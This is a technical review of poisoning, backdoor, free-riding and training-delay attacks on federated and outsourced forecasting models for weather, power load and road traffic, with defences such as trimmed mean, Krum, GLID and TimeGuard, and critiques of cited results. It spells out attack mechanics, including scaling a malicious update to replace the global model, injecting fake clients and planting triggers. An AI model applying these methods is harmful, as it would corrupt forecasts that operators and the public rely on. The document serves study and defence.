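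Poisoning raised the global forecast error by up to 131 percent, and learned perturbations consistently did more harm than random noise. Sievers and colleagues call their generator a generative adversarial network, but it lacks the discriminator, which would normally train it to produce realistic data. Limiting the size of each change does not guarantee that the altered series still looks like a building's load.

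The damage was greatest when few buildings trained together. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of attacks on power grids, explains that federated training dilutes the influence of one contaminated participant but gives attackers more entry points. When only a few buildings take part, the dilution is small, but attackers still have the extra entry points.

### Why a small error can be enough

Poisoning an image classifier has no visible effect unless it pushes an image across the boundary into the wrong class. Forecasts have no such boundary, so every push changes the output, and a small push in a useful direction may help the attacker more than a large random one. For example, a company that sells electricity at short notice profits when suppliers underestimate demand and have to buy the difference late. It would need forecasts that are only a few percent too low every evening, since an absurd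 forecast would attract attention.

A small shift barely affects the usual measures of accuracy. If a model's errors average zero, a constant shift b raises its mean squared error by b². For a temperature model with a root mean squared error of 2 K, a shift of 0.2 K raises the mean squared error from 4 to 4.04, or 1 percent. (One kelvin, K, is the same size of step as one degree Celsius.)

The mean signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, is much more sensitive. Over 10,000 independent forecasts, chance would move it by about 2/√10,000 = 0.02 K, a tenth of the shift. Errors at neighbouring places and times are not independent, so a real check would need more data. An attacker could also evade the check by shifting winter forecasts down and summer forecasts up.

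### One poisoned client in nine

Suppose nine clients with equally many records use squared error to fit a single constant w to their temperatures. The constant that minimises squared error is the mean of the targets. Eight clients have a mean of m. The ninth has the same data but trains on y − β, so its best constant is m − β. The server averages all nine:

$$w = \frac{8m + (m-\beta)}{9} = m - \frac{\beta}{9}.$$

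With β = 2 K, the global forecast is 0.22 K too low. Repeating the attack does not increase the shift. Once the global constant is m − β/9, each of the eight honest clients pulls it up in proportion to β/9 and the attacker pulls it down in proportion to 8β/9, so the pulls cancel. Taking more local steps brings the model to this balance sooner but does not change the shift, because each step closes the same fraction of every client's gap.

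The attacker can still lower the global forecast by the full 2 K if it trains on y − 18 K. It can get about the same shift by training on y − 2 K and multiplying its update by nine, provided the honest clients' updates are close to zero. If the server weights clients by the number of records they report, a client that claims as many records as the other eight together gets half the total weight and shifts the forecast by β/2. In a mobile network, an attacker might also add clients by setting up fake base stations.

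The number of local steps affects each client's influence when the clients' inputs differ. In the model ŷ = wx, a client's gradient is proportional to the mean square of its inputs. With nine clients and one step per round, a client whose mean square is eight times that of each other client has as much influence as the other eight combined. If all clients train until they reach their own best w, they have equal influence again.

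In a nonlinear model, averaging the weights can give a different result from averaging the forecasts. Suppose a model's forecast is the product of two weights, a and b. Eight honest clients send a = b = 1, and one attacker, who wants a forecast of 0, sends a = b = 0. Both averages are 8/9, so the forecast falls from 1 to 64/81, or about 0.79. This drop of 0.21 is almost twice the 0.11 drop the attacker would cause by setting only a to 0.

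β/9 is still a reasonable first estimate for a constant shift in a deep network. The network can lower all its forecasts by changing only the constant that its last layer adds, and the server averages that constant exactly as it averages w in the example.

### A biased temperature forecast

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting* (Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni, 2025) simulates this attack with nine clients and a deep network. It uses temperatures two metres above the ground, at three-hour intervals from 2015 to 2020, from CERRA, a European reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. The study divides the map into a three-by-three grid of tiles, one for each client. Each tile has 64 × 64 points spaced 5.5 km apart, so each client holds a region about 350 km wide.

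The forecasting model is a U-Net, a convolutional network that compresses a map and then rebuilds it at full resolution. It receives the current temperature map and the one from three hours earlier, and predicts the map three hours ahead. The server combines the clients' weights with FedAvg. In the experiments, training lasted ten rounds of ten passes each over the local data, although an earlier passage of the paper gives five rounds of two passes. The model's mean absolute error without an attack was 1.51 K.

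In the global bias attack, the malicious clients lower all their targets by β = 2 K and leave the inputs unchanged. In the patch attack, they overwrite a 20 × 20-point square in the upper left corner of every target map with the highest value on the temperature scale, 318 K or 45 °C. The clients begin each attack either at the start of training or halfway through. The table shows results for attacks that begin at the start. Its last column gives the results for trimmed mean, an aggregation rule that discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging.

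| Attack | Poisoned clients | Mean squared error, FedAvg | Mean bias, FedAvg | Mean squared error, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | 4.12 | −0.04 K | 4.39 |
| Global bias | 1 of 9 | 7.74 | −1.88 K | 4.68 |
| Global bias | 3 of 9 | 8.60 | −2.08 K | 4.30 |
| Global bias | 5 of 9 | 8.25 | −2.09 K | 4.35 |
| Patch | 1 of 9 | 4.27 | 0.39 K | 15.81 |
| Patch | 3 of 9 | 4.74 | 0.18 K | 33.35 |
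| Patch | 5 of 9 | 22.17 | 1.11 K | 22.42 |

One client with a false bias of 2 K thus lowered the global forecast by 1.84 K compared with the undisturbed model, about eight times the 0.22 K (β/9) of the simple example. To have this effect through plain averaging, the poisoned client would need 92 percent of the total weight. Chichifoi and colleagues do not make this comparison with β/9. They attribute the shift to a persistent bias that comes to dominate the model as the server repeatedly aggregates it, but in the simple example repetition does not increase the shift because the honest clients' updates counteract the bias in every round.

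The clients take tens of thousands of steps per round, and their networks may drift far apart in that time. Nonlinearity could then explain some of the difference, but there is no obvious reason why it would let one client outweigh eight. A mistake in the code or the evaluation is also possible. The code is public, so others can check.

One row of their results is certainly wrong. When a single client starts the bias attack halfway through training, they report a mean bias of −1.745 K and a mean absolute error of 1.597 K, but the mean absolute error can't be smaller than the magnitude of the mean bias. The row's squared and absolute errors also match, to three decimals, those of the patch attack by one client from the same point. The abstract's figure of "up to -1.7 K" for one client seems to come from this row. The −1.88 K in the table above is at least consistent with its reported squared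 error of 7.74, since 4.12 + 1.88² is close to that, at 7.65.

The patch attack hardly changed the mean squared error when one or three of the nine clients were poisoned. With five poisoned from the start, the error was more than five times that of the undisturbed model, and regional anomalies exceeded +3.5 K. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole map, so it has to learn where the corner is to reproduce the patch. Averaging probably preserves this less well than it preserves a constant shift.

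Chichifoi and colleagues also found that patch attacks by one or three clients did more damage if they began late, and suggest that honest training dilutes an early attack. The evidence is thin, because with three clients the squared errors were 4.742 for the early attack and 4.756 for the late one, and with one client the comparison relies on the figures that also appear in the faulty row.

### What trimming did to the two attacks

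Chichifoi and colleagues report that trimmed mean limited the increase in squared error under the bias attack to between 2 and 13 percent, but increased the error under the patch attack by 281 to 603 percent. Their figures give slightly different ranges. Under the bias attack, the error with trimmed mean was 4 to 14 percent higher than with FedAvg without an attack. Under the patch attack, it was 270 to 603 percent higher than with FedAvg under the same attack. The patch range covers one and three poisoned clients. With five, trimmed mean and FedAvg performed equally badly.

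They attribute the contrast to differences between regions. A uniform shift moves the poisoned weights outside the range of honest clients' weights, so trimming removes them. A patch changes the weights no more than differences in climate do, so trimming keeps the poisoned values and discards honest ones.

The explanation for the bias attack can't hold for five poisoned clients, though it may hold for one. The trimmed mean used a ratio of 0.2, which removes at most two of nine values at each end. Even if all the values removed at the lower end were poisoned, at least three of the five remaining values would still be poisoned. The shift should therefore remain in the trimmed mean, yet the squared error was 4.35, slightly below the 4.39 for trimmed mean without any attack.

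The explanation accounts for why trimmed mean does not help against the patch attack, but not for why it makes the error so much larger. FedAvg also keeps the poisoned values, and its error stayed at 4.27 with one poisoned client. With trimmed mean the error rose to 15.81, although trimming raises that client's share of the average only from one ninth to at most one fifth. Trimmed mean did well without an attack, so discarding honest values does not by itself ruin the model. Choosing a defence for a weather consortium from these results would be premature.

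### What the attacker needs in the temperature study

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which concerns poisoning of classifiers, sets out conditions for a realistic attacker. The attacker sees only the global model and its own training, can't use other clients' data or updates, and acts only in rounds it would normally join. One weather institute that lowers its own targets meets these conditions. For three or five institutes to do the same, they would have to be working together, or one intruder would have to have broken into them all. An attacker who controls five of the nine institutes also violates the assumption of Chichifoi and colleagues that the attacker controls only a small subset of the clients.

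The paper suggests that a compromised sensor could inject biased readings without looking suspicious. But a thermometer that always reads 2 K too low lowers both the inputs and the targets, so the change from one reading to the next stays correct. A three-hour forecast is largely the latest reading plus an expected change, so a model trained on such data would probably still make nearly correct forecasts for honest stations. To bias those forecasts, the attacker has to reach the software that separates inputs from targets, which takes more access than tampering with an instrument.

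If the client's training examples overlap, this manipulation makes the same hour appear with its true temperature as an input and a temperature 2 K lower as a target. The institute could find this contradiction by comparing the two values, but the server can't. The effect on the forecasts would be easier to notice, because every honest institute receives the global model and can check against its own thermometers three hours later whether the forecast was too low.

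Chichifoi and colleagues warn that such an attack could hide warming trends. The attack might mislead a user who sees only the forecasts, but climate scientists derive trends from observations, which it does not change. Frost warnings and heating-demand forecasts are more plausible targets, because users must act on them before the actual temperature is known.

### Prolonging the training

Manzoor's federated communication round attack (Fed-CRA) prolongs training without harming accuracy. He tested it on load data from PJM, an American grid operator, divided among ten simulated clients with 2,267 readings each. The server stops training once the global model's loss has not improved significantly for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker multiplies the constants in the first layer of a client's model by a new random number between 0.5 and 1. This presumably makes the loss fluctuate, so that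 it occasionally falls enough to count as an improvement and restart the 20-round count.

Training took 72 rounds without the attack and 485 when the attacker altered the updates of all ten clients, while the percentage error of the forecasts stayed the same. With half of the clients compromised, training took 263 rounds. The journal version, *Novel Stealth Communication Round Attack and Robust Incentivized Federated Averaging* (2025), gives the rise from 72 to 485 in its abstract, along with a rise from 92 to 310 on a second dataset, but does not mention there that reaching 485 required control of every client.

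Both versions also report that, for a 38-kilobyte model, the energy each device uses for communication rose from 41.04 to 276.35 kWh. These figures are about a million times too large because the calculation multiplies energy use per gigabyte by a size in kilobytes. With matching units, Manzoor's formula gives about 0.05 watt-hours without the attack and 0.3 with it. Traffic per device rises from 5.4 to 36.9 megabytes, which could matter on a slow meter network.

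The delay is a more serious drawback, because at one round per hour, training would take 20 days instead of three. Each device would also do nearly seven times as much local training, which the energy formula does not include.

Manzoor assumes that the attacker cannot access the clients' data but intercepts their updates on the way to the server, decrypts them and forwards altered versions. An attacker who could do this to every client could replace the global model with any other, so it is unclear why they would aim only for a delay. A single malicious client could use the same method, but with much less effect.

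The server could also limit the delay simply by setting a maximum number of rounds, which would have little effect on the forecasts because the attack does not reduce accuracy. Manzoor instead proposes an aggregation rule that gives more weight to clients whose updates have resembled those of the majority. With half the clients compromised, this rule reduced the number of rounds from 263 to 120. Four existing robust methods failed to detect the attack in the same test because they rely on malicious clients performing badly, and the compromised clients did not.

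### Taking the model without contributing data

A free-rider wants the global model without training on its own data, so it has to send the server something that passes for an honest update. In *Deceptive Synthetic Updates*, Lee, Gong and Kang (2025) let free-riders train on artificial series made by two pre-trained forecasting models, Chronos and TimesFM. The clients' shared task was to train a classifier to recognise sleep stages from EEG recordings, not to forecast.

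The free-rider cuts a real recording of 3,000 values into chunks of 64. The forecasting model predicts the 64 values that follow each chunk, and the free-rider joins these predictions into a new series, which keeps the recording's real sleep-stage label. If the forecasts are good, the new series is roughly the original shifted by 64 values. The simulated free-rider has real recordings and correct labels, which a participant with no data would lack. The experiment fits a hospital that has data but refuses to use it, even indirectly through an honest update.

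Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. With only honest clients, standard federated averaging classified 77.4 percent of the test recordings correctly. With 30 free-riders, accuracy changed by less than 1 percent. With 70, it fell by between 4.1 and 9.5 percent, depending on the forecasting model. When all 100 clients were free-riders, accuracy fell from about 81 percent to between 28 and 45 percent across six training methods.

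Lee and colleagues found that the attack does little damage. They also conclude that it deceives federated systems, but they ran no method for detecting free-riders, so the experiment doesn't show whether a server would notice them. Nor did they test training without the 70 free-riders. The 30 honest clients might have trained an equally good model alone, in which case the artificial series added nothing.

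A free-rider in a forecasting consortium wouldn't need labels, because the targets are later values of the series. It could take any public load curve, extend it with the forecasting model Chronos, and train on the result. The global model would then learn partly from Chronos's forecasts, including their mistakes. But the free-rider could also use Chronos directly, so free-riding would be worthwhile mainly if the shared model were clearly better or if the consortium paid its members for their data.

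## Backdoors in forecasting models

Honest institutes can detect a constant bias in temperature forecasts by comparing them with their own readings. A backdoor avoids such checks because the model forecasts normally until the recent history contains the trigger, a short pattern of values. The model then returns a false forecast in a shape the attacker chose beforehand, such as a hump in electricity demand or a steady rise in traffic.

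The model learns both behaviours in the same training run. If $D_c$ is the set of clean windows and $D_p$ the set of poisoned ones, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',p)\in D_p}\,\ell\big(f_w(x'),\,p\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the forecast error, $x'$ a history that contains the trigger, and $p$ the false future. The first term keeps the model accurate on honest input, and the second ties the false future to the trigger.

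A backdoor requires the attacker to interfere with training and later make the trigger appear in live readings. Ordinary poisoning, such as the temperature bias, requires only the first step, while evasion, such as feeding false satellite readings to GenCast, requires only the second. An attacker who can falsify live readings may therefore not need a backdoor. The main benefit of planting one is control over the shape of the false forecast.

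### Three attacks and the access they need

In 2024, Lin and colleagues presented BackTime, the first backdoor attack on forecasting models. Their attacker can alter the training dataset, but the victim trains the model. This would fit a company that trains its own model on public or purchased data. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the victim outsources training to a platform the attacker controls. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) again assumes an attacker who controls only the data and does not know which model the victim will train. In its temporally decoupled attack (TDBA), the false pattern can begin some time after the trigger, with a different delay for each variable.

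| Attack | Control over training data | Control over training | What the attacker must reach later | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | Yes | No | The latest readings of every variable it wants to falsify | Up to 12 steps |
| BadTime | Yes | Yes, except the model's architecture | A few input variables | 96 to 720 steps |
| TDBA | Yes | No | The latest readings of every variable it wants to falsify | 12 steps |

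The later access may be the hardest condition to meet. The standard BackTime experiment attacks 30 percent of the variables, which in a network of 300 road sensors would mean falsifying 90 sensors at once. BadTime's main experiments alter only two variables, changing 14 of the 96 readings in each, yet *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) criticises BadTime for assuming control over all input variables. Its other objection, that BadTime requires full control of the training process, is stronger.

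Liu and colleagues explain the use of delayed patterns with the example of an attacker who wants to worsen an evening traffic jam. The false forecasts would start an hour after the trigger for the main road and two and a half hours after it for the roads around metro stations. Their experiments don't test delays that long. A seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes in traffic data recorded every five minutes.

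### Success and clean error

Nguyen and colleagues ran BackTime on PEMS03, a public dataset of California road traffic, with triggers at 3 percent of the time steps. Averaged over three types of model, the mean absolute error on clean input was 17.61 with the backdoor and 17.58 without it, so an owner who tested the model on clean data would not notice the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by 14.20 on average, which means the model matched the false pattern more closely than it normally matched real traffic. This difference varied by architecture, from 9.1 for one model to 22.7 for another.

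BackTime works less well over longer horizons. Xiang and colleagues tested it and another attack, BadTime, on six models and seven datasets, mostly with forecasts of 96 steps. They measured the average distance between the triggered forecast and a version of the true future in which the attacker's pattern replaces the first 52 steps. The distance was 0.673 for BackTime and 0.288 for BadTime. Models without a backdoor, given clean input, averaged about 0.72, so BackTime barely moved the forecasts toward the attacker's pattern. BadTime raised the average error on clean input by only 0.7 percent.

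BadTime's advantage comes partly from assuming a stronger attacker, who can change the training procedure as well as the data. Xiang and colleagues also tuned two settings of their attack separately for each combination of model and dataset. Their longest test used 720 hourly values (30 days) from an electricity transformer. The distance was 0.505 for BadTime, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for the clean model. The false pattern covered only the first 396 hours, so the test doesn't show that an attacker can control all 30 days.

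TDBA's results vary more between datasets. The table gives averages over three models. Liu and colleagues built two versions, which generate the trigger differently.

| Dataset | Distance from the false pattern: BackTime | TDBA, inverse version | TDBA, graph version | Clean error: BackTime | TDBA, inverse version | TDBA, graph version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 23.22 | 3.48 | 3.68 | 10.69 | 15.63 | 10.81 |
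| Traffic, PEMS03 | 22.04 | 19.72 | 17.21 | 17.53 | 17.51 | 18.32 |
| Traffic, PEMS08 | 25.10 | 17.79 | 17.52 | 18.99 | 19.21 | 18.32 |
| Transformer, hourly | 2.74 | 2.22 | 2.90 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.00 |

On the weather data, the inverse version's forecasts came closest to the false pattern, but its error on clean data was 46 percent higher than BackTime's, which a careful owner might notice. The graph version came almost as close with hardly any increase in that error. On the transformer data, the graph version did worse than BackTime. The comparison also favours TDBA because the test varies the delay from one variable to the next, which BackTime was not designed for.

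Looking for strange values in the input is unlikely to expose the trigger. Xiang and colleagues trained two anomaly detectors on clean data and set them to raise false alarms on 5 percent of clean windows. The detectors flagged no more than 8 percent of BadTime's triggered windows on any dataset, averaged over the six models. They were much better at finding a crude shift of three standard deviations in the same places. A BadTime trigger starts as a piece of real data, and training keeps it smooth and within the variable's usual range.

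### Forecast error and actual harm

These experiments measure how closely a forecast follows the attacker's pattern, but a grid operator cares more about the decisions based on the forecast. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated backdoors in forecasts that help run local power networks and found that forecast error is a poor measure of the damage.

One of the tasks was voltage control on four standard test networks. Decisions based on an unattacked model's forecasts scored 11 percent worse than the best possible decisions. The gap grew to 46 percent under the BackTime attack and to 87 percent under an attack designed around the operator's task, even though the second attack distorted the forecasts less than BackTime did.

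In a case study that also included batteries and electric cars, the false forecast overestimated solar output, so the network's battery did not store enough energy in advance and the network had to buy electricity at peak prices. The error did not change the settings of the voltage-regulating transformer or the capacitors. The damage in a real network would depend on which decisions the error affects and on the network's equipment and rules, such as whether the operator can limit car charging at short notice.

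### Why existing defences often fail

Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen backdoor defences from classification to forecasting. Most barely weakened the attack, and they identify two main reasons.

Many defences accept or reject a whole training window. If the attacker has altered three of ten variables, the seven clean ones hide the altered ones. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger have a similar problem, because they search across all the variables and return a blurred pattern.

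The second reason is that training error is less useful for detecting poisoning in forecasting than in classification. Some defences look for examples that a classifier learns unusually quickly, which is often a sign of poisoning. In forecasting, the errors on poisoned and clean windows become similar within the first few passes over the data. Overlap between windows makes them even harder to tell apart. In the standard BackTime setting, a window has 12 observations and 12 targets, the trigger covers four steps, and the false pattern covers the next seven. 34 windows contain at least one of these 11 altered values, but only one has the complete trigger in its observations and the complete pattern in its targets. The others contain incomplete or misplaced pieces, so they are hard to classify as poisoned or clean.

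Defences that check the input at forecasting time did little better than chance. They also multiplied the computing time. In one case, making 200 forecasts went from taking about 2 seconds to more than 200 seconds. Methods that retrain or repair the model helped somewhat, but they need data that the owner knows is clean. Clean data is hard to guarantee for time series because a person can't recognise a poisoned load curve as easily as a mislabelled photograph.

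### Training channel by channel

TimeGuard, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, judges each variable, or channel, separately. For every window t and channel c, a mask $m_{t,c}$ is 1 if the defence trusts the data and 0 if it does not. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\;\ell\big(f_w^{(c)}(x_t),\,y_t^{(c)}\big),$$

where $f_w^{(c)}(x_t)$ is the forecast for channel c and $y_t^{(c)}$ its target. The model still receives all channels as input, but it does not learn from targets that the defence distrusts. If three of ten channels are suspicious, the other seven remain useful.

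TimeGuard uses two tests to choose the first trusted windows. One trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. Poisoned windows tend to be harder to reconstruct this way because the attacker built the link to run forwards, from the trigger to the false pattern. The other test flags windows with very close neighbours, because poisoned windows resemble each other more than real ones do. Training starts with windows that pass both tests. TimeGuard then gradually adds more, up to half of the data, choosing windows with low forecast error from among those that are not too similar to the flagged ones.

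The table shows results for BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over three models. A higher number in the last column is better for the defender.

| Defence | Needs known clean data | Error on clean input | Distance from the false pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures, which filter whole windows | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Anti-backdoor learning, which uses training error | No | 18.8 | 14.5 |
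| Fine-pruning, which removes neurons and retrains | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard without separate channels | No | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| TimeGuard | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

TimeGuard loses almost all of its effect without separate channels, which supports the first explanation for why other defences fail. The full method took 58 percent longer to train than an undefended model but adds no delay to forecasting. When the training data contained no attack, it raised the error by about 2 percent, a modest drawback for an owner who doesn't know whether the data are clean.

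TimeGuard's results are weaker on quarter-hourly transformer data. Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that it keeps clean error within 5 percent of the undefended model's, which is true on PEMS03. On the transformer data, however, clean error rose by about 8 percent under a simple attack with a fixed random trigger and by 14 percent under BackTime. Under BackTime on the same data, TimeGuard also moved the forecasts only slightly further from the false pattern than PDB did (1.44 against 1.42).

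If a forecast is far from the false pattern, the attacker missed the target, but the forecast may still be wrong. The trigger still replaces real readings, and in the examples that Nguyen and colleagues plot, the forecasts only partly recover the true trend. An operator could make a damaging decision even when the defence counts as a success.

TimeGuard was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works and makes the poisoned windows more varied and easier to reconstruct backwards. The distance was 30.6 with TimeGuard and 15.3 without it. The theoretical argument is that similar poisoned windows make a backdoor more reliable. For a simplified model, the proof gives an upper limit on the attacker's error that shrinks as the windows become more alike. This shows that similarity helps an attacker, but not that every successful attack needs it. A trigger that resembles a common pattern,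 such as a steady rise, remains difficult to remove without discarding honest data.

TimeGuard also works only if the defender runs the training. A victim who outsources training, as in the BadTime scenario, can only try to repair the finished model. Xiang and colleagues tested such repairs on three datasets and measured how much of the backdoor they removed, with 100 percent meaning that the forecasts were as far from the false pattern as those of a model without a backdoor. Retraining on 10 percent of the original training data removed 29 to 65 percent of the backdoor, and retraining on half removed 86 to 95 percent. In every case, error on clean data stayed close to that of a model without a backdoor, so the victim could not use it to judge whether the repair had worked.

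### What changes in federated training

All four studies assume central or outsourced training, and none measures how a backdoor spreads through a federation. Some effects can be inferred from how the server averages updates, but they need direct tests on forecasting models.

Averaging dilutes a malicious client's contribution. In the earlier example with nine clients, the honest clients' data kept one client's temperature bias to a ninth of its intended size. Honest clients' data may weaken a backdoor less, because the trigger rarely appears in them.

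Suppose a model has one parameter v that affects the forecast only when the trigger is present. Eight honest clients never see the trigger and return v unchanged. The ninth always returns the value v* that it wants. Starting from zero, the server's average after t rounds is

$$v_t = v^*\left(1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^t\right).$$

The backdoor has 11 percent of its intended strength after one round, 69 percent after ten and 91 percent after twenty. With 1,000 clients that all take part in every round, it would reach 10 percent after about 105 rounds. Dilution here delays the attack but does not stop it. Real networks have no separate parameter for the trigger, so training by honest clients also changes the weights that hold the backdoor. This may weaken the backdoor, especially after the attacker leaves.

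An attacker who uses the ninefold scaling from the temperature example can make the global model nearly equal to their own in a single round, which researchers call model replacement. The server may notice or limit the unusually large update this produces. A client that poisons the model slowly doesn't need to send such a large update.

Like BadTime's attacker, a malicious client controls data and training, but only its own share. It lacks the other clients' data, which BadTime uses to design the trigger. It must also get the trigger into the inputs of the forecasts it wants to falsify. A household can put a trigger into its own meter readings, but this would normally falsify only its own forecast. That could still be profitable if a grid operator pays customers for using less electricity than forecast, because the household could inflate its forecast and be paid for a reduction it didn't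 make.

An attacker can reach the model's input more easily if the clients hold different variables of one joint model. A wind farm supplies part of the input to its competitors' forecasts, so it could deliver a trigger through its normal messages. BadTime suggests that a trigger can work partly through related variables, although the variables the attack selects usually include the one whose forecast it is meant to falsify. The joint model would have to be nonlinear, because a vector autoregression multiplies every reading by a fixed coefficient and so can't respond to one particular pattern and ignore the rest.

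TimeGuard does not transfer directly to a federated server, because it has to compare individual windows and the server receives only model updates. Clients could run it on their own data. This might protect an honest client against a compromised sensor or data supplier, but a malicious client would not run it, and the honest clients would find nothing suspicious in their own records.

Each client could also try to weaken a backdoor by retraining the finished global model on its own data before using it. Xiang and colleagues removed between 29 and 65 percent of the backdoor by retraining with a 10 percent sample of the data the model had trained on. With nine equal clients, each holds a similar share, 11 percent of the total, but its data cover only its own region or household. One household among thousands would also have far less data for retraining.

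## Telling hostile updates from unusual ones

Because a server can't inspect the data behind the updates, robust aggregation rules compare the updates with one another to limit how far any one client can move the global model. These rules depend on a standard for what an honest update looks like, which is hard to find when clients have very different data.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose m clients each send a model, and $\theta_{i,j}$ is client i's value for parameter j. The coordinate-wise median gives each parameter of the global model the middle one of the values the clients sent. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest:

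$$\theta_j = \frac{1}{m-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{m-b}\theta_{(i),j},$$

where $\theta_{(i),j}$ is the i-th smallest value. Both rules treat every parameter separately, so the result usually mixes values from many clients.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects one client's complete model. The server gives each client the score

$$s_i = \sum_{k \in N_i}\lVert \theta_i - \theta_k\rVert_2^2 ,$$

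where $N_i$ contains the m − f − 2 models nearest to client i's, and f is the number of malicious clients the server expects. The model with the lowest score becomes the new global model. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring models instead.

All three rules require most clients to be honest. They also assume that honest updates lie close together, so a value far from the others is probably false. *LOGSAFE* (Nguyen, An and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that assumption for time series. Image classifiers trained by different clients tend to learn similar features for each class, which makes a poisoned model stand out, but forecasting models trained on different series keep different patterns, so a poisoned model can go unnoticed among them.

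### A factory among households

In an example with a single parameter, three households send updates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and a factory sends 0.90, so the mean of the honest updates is 0.315. An attacker copies the first household and also sends 0.10.

Trimming one value at each end removes the factory's 0.90 and one of the two 0.10s, leaving an average of 0.12, which is also the median. With f = 1, Krum scores each client by its distances to its two nearest neighbours. The attacker and the household it copied get the lowest scores, because each has a neighbour at distance zero, so Krum returns 0.10. All three rules discard the factory's value, while the attacker's value still affects the result. The plain average, 0.272, is closer to the honest mean than the result of any of the three rules.

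A less subtle attacker who sends 100 moves the plain average to 20.25 but the trimmed mean only to 0.39. The trimmed mean also keeps the factory's value, because it now discards the attacker's as the highest. The rules thus protect best against attackers who send extreme values.

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) describes a known attack called mimic, in which all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. It is hard to detect because the copied update is genuine. In this example, though, the attacker causes little of the damage. If the server drops the highest and lowest of the four honest updates, it gets 0.13, so the defence discards the factory's update even when nobody attacks.

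Whether that counts as damage depends on the model's purpose. A value of 0.12 suits the three households better than 0.315, but the factory may matter more than all the households together to a grid operator who wants to know the total load.

### Fake base stations in Milan

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of these rules on forecasting in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*. They used recorded internet traffic from Milan to simulate 100 base stations, each covering a square about 235 metres wide and forecasting traffic one step ahead.

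In an attack called fake traffic injection, the attacker adds fake base stations instead of breaking into real ones. The attacker has no traffic data, doesn't know the aggregation rule or the other stations' updates, and sees only the initial and current global models. In every round, the fake stations send a model that pulls the global model towards a poor base model and beyond it.

The table shows the mean absolute error under nine rules when a fifth of the stations were fake or, for the older attacks, compromised. Zhang and colleagues cap all errors at 100.

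| Rule | No attack | Five older attacks | Fake traffic injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.211 | 0.698 to 100 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.211 to 0.217 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.211 to 0.239 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 to 100 | 100 |
| FoolsGold, which weights clients by how similar their updates are | 0.213 | 0.934 to 100 | 100 |
| FABA, which drops the models farthest from the mean | 0.219 | 0.623 to 100 | 100 |
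| FLTrust, which compares updates with one from the server's own data | 0.242 | 0.234 to 100 | 100 |
| FLAIR, which tracks changes in the direction of updates | 0.216 | 0.228 to 100 | 100 |
| GLID, the researchers' own defence | 0.211 | 0.211 to 0.212 | 72.4 |

The median and trimmed mean withstood all the older attacks, so these simple rules can work on traffic data. Their collapse under the new attack is harder to explain. If only a fifth of the stations are fake, the median of every parameter still lies within the range of the honest values, so the fake stations can't move the model far in one round. A small bias could build up over many rounds, but the honest stations' updates should correct the model more strongly as its forecasts get worse. The median's error also rose abruptly, from 0.258 with 10 percent fake stations to the cap with 20 percent.

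The squared errors add to the doubt, because a mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. For GLID under the new attack, Zhang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 72.4, whose square is about 5,240, but a mean squared error of 27.5. All five absolute errors in their comparison that fall between 0.3 and the cap have the same problem, so the two measures can't come from the same forecasts on the same scale.

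In global-local inconsistency detection (GLID), the server calculates the mean and standard deviation of the clients' values for each parameter and treats any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as malicious. It averages the rest, giving less weight to values farther from the mean. In the factory example, the server removes nothing and gets an average of 0.162, in which the attacker's value has 3.7 times the weight of the factory's.

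A limit of three standard deviations is too wide to catch a large group of attackers. The fake stations in this attack all send the same false value. If they make up a fifth of the clients, they pull the mean towards that value and increase the standard deviation, so they are never more than two standard deviations from the mean.

Zhang and colleagues convert the limits into percentiles and test different ones. Four of the five older attacks drove the error to the cap when GLID dropped only the lowest 10 percent of values, but all five failed when it dropped the lowest 20 or 30 percent. The server therefore had to discard a share of values at least as large as the share of participants who were attackers, which a real server doesn't know.

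The attack also requires the server to accept the fake stations as clients. A mobile operator knows which stations it owns and could require each one to prove its identity before training, even though a device that imitates a station may be cheap to build. The simulation omits this step. The attack is more relevant to a network that private households can join.

### Judging a model by its length

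Trimming each parameter separately ignores how a client's parameters fit together. Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, therefore propose to keep or drop each model as a whole. The server calculates the length of every client's list of parameters,

$$\lVert w_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_{i,j}^2}\,,$$

drops the longest and the shortest, and averages the rest. It then moves the global model a tenth of the way towards this average. An attacker who multiplies its update to outweigh the others usually produces an unusually long list, while a very short one may come from a broken or barely trained client.

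The rule was tested on smart-grid data, but not on forecasting. Ten simulated nodes trained a network to sort short voltage recordings into five types, such as normal voltage, a dip or a brief transient. The data was split very unevenly, and some nodes had no recordings of some types. Without an attack, the global model still classified every test recording correctly even though the rule dropped two honest models per round, but this was an easy task.

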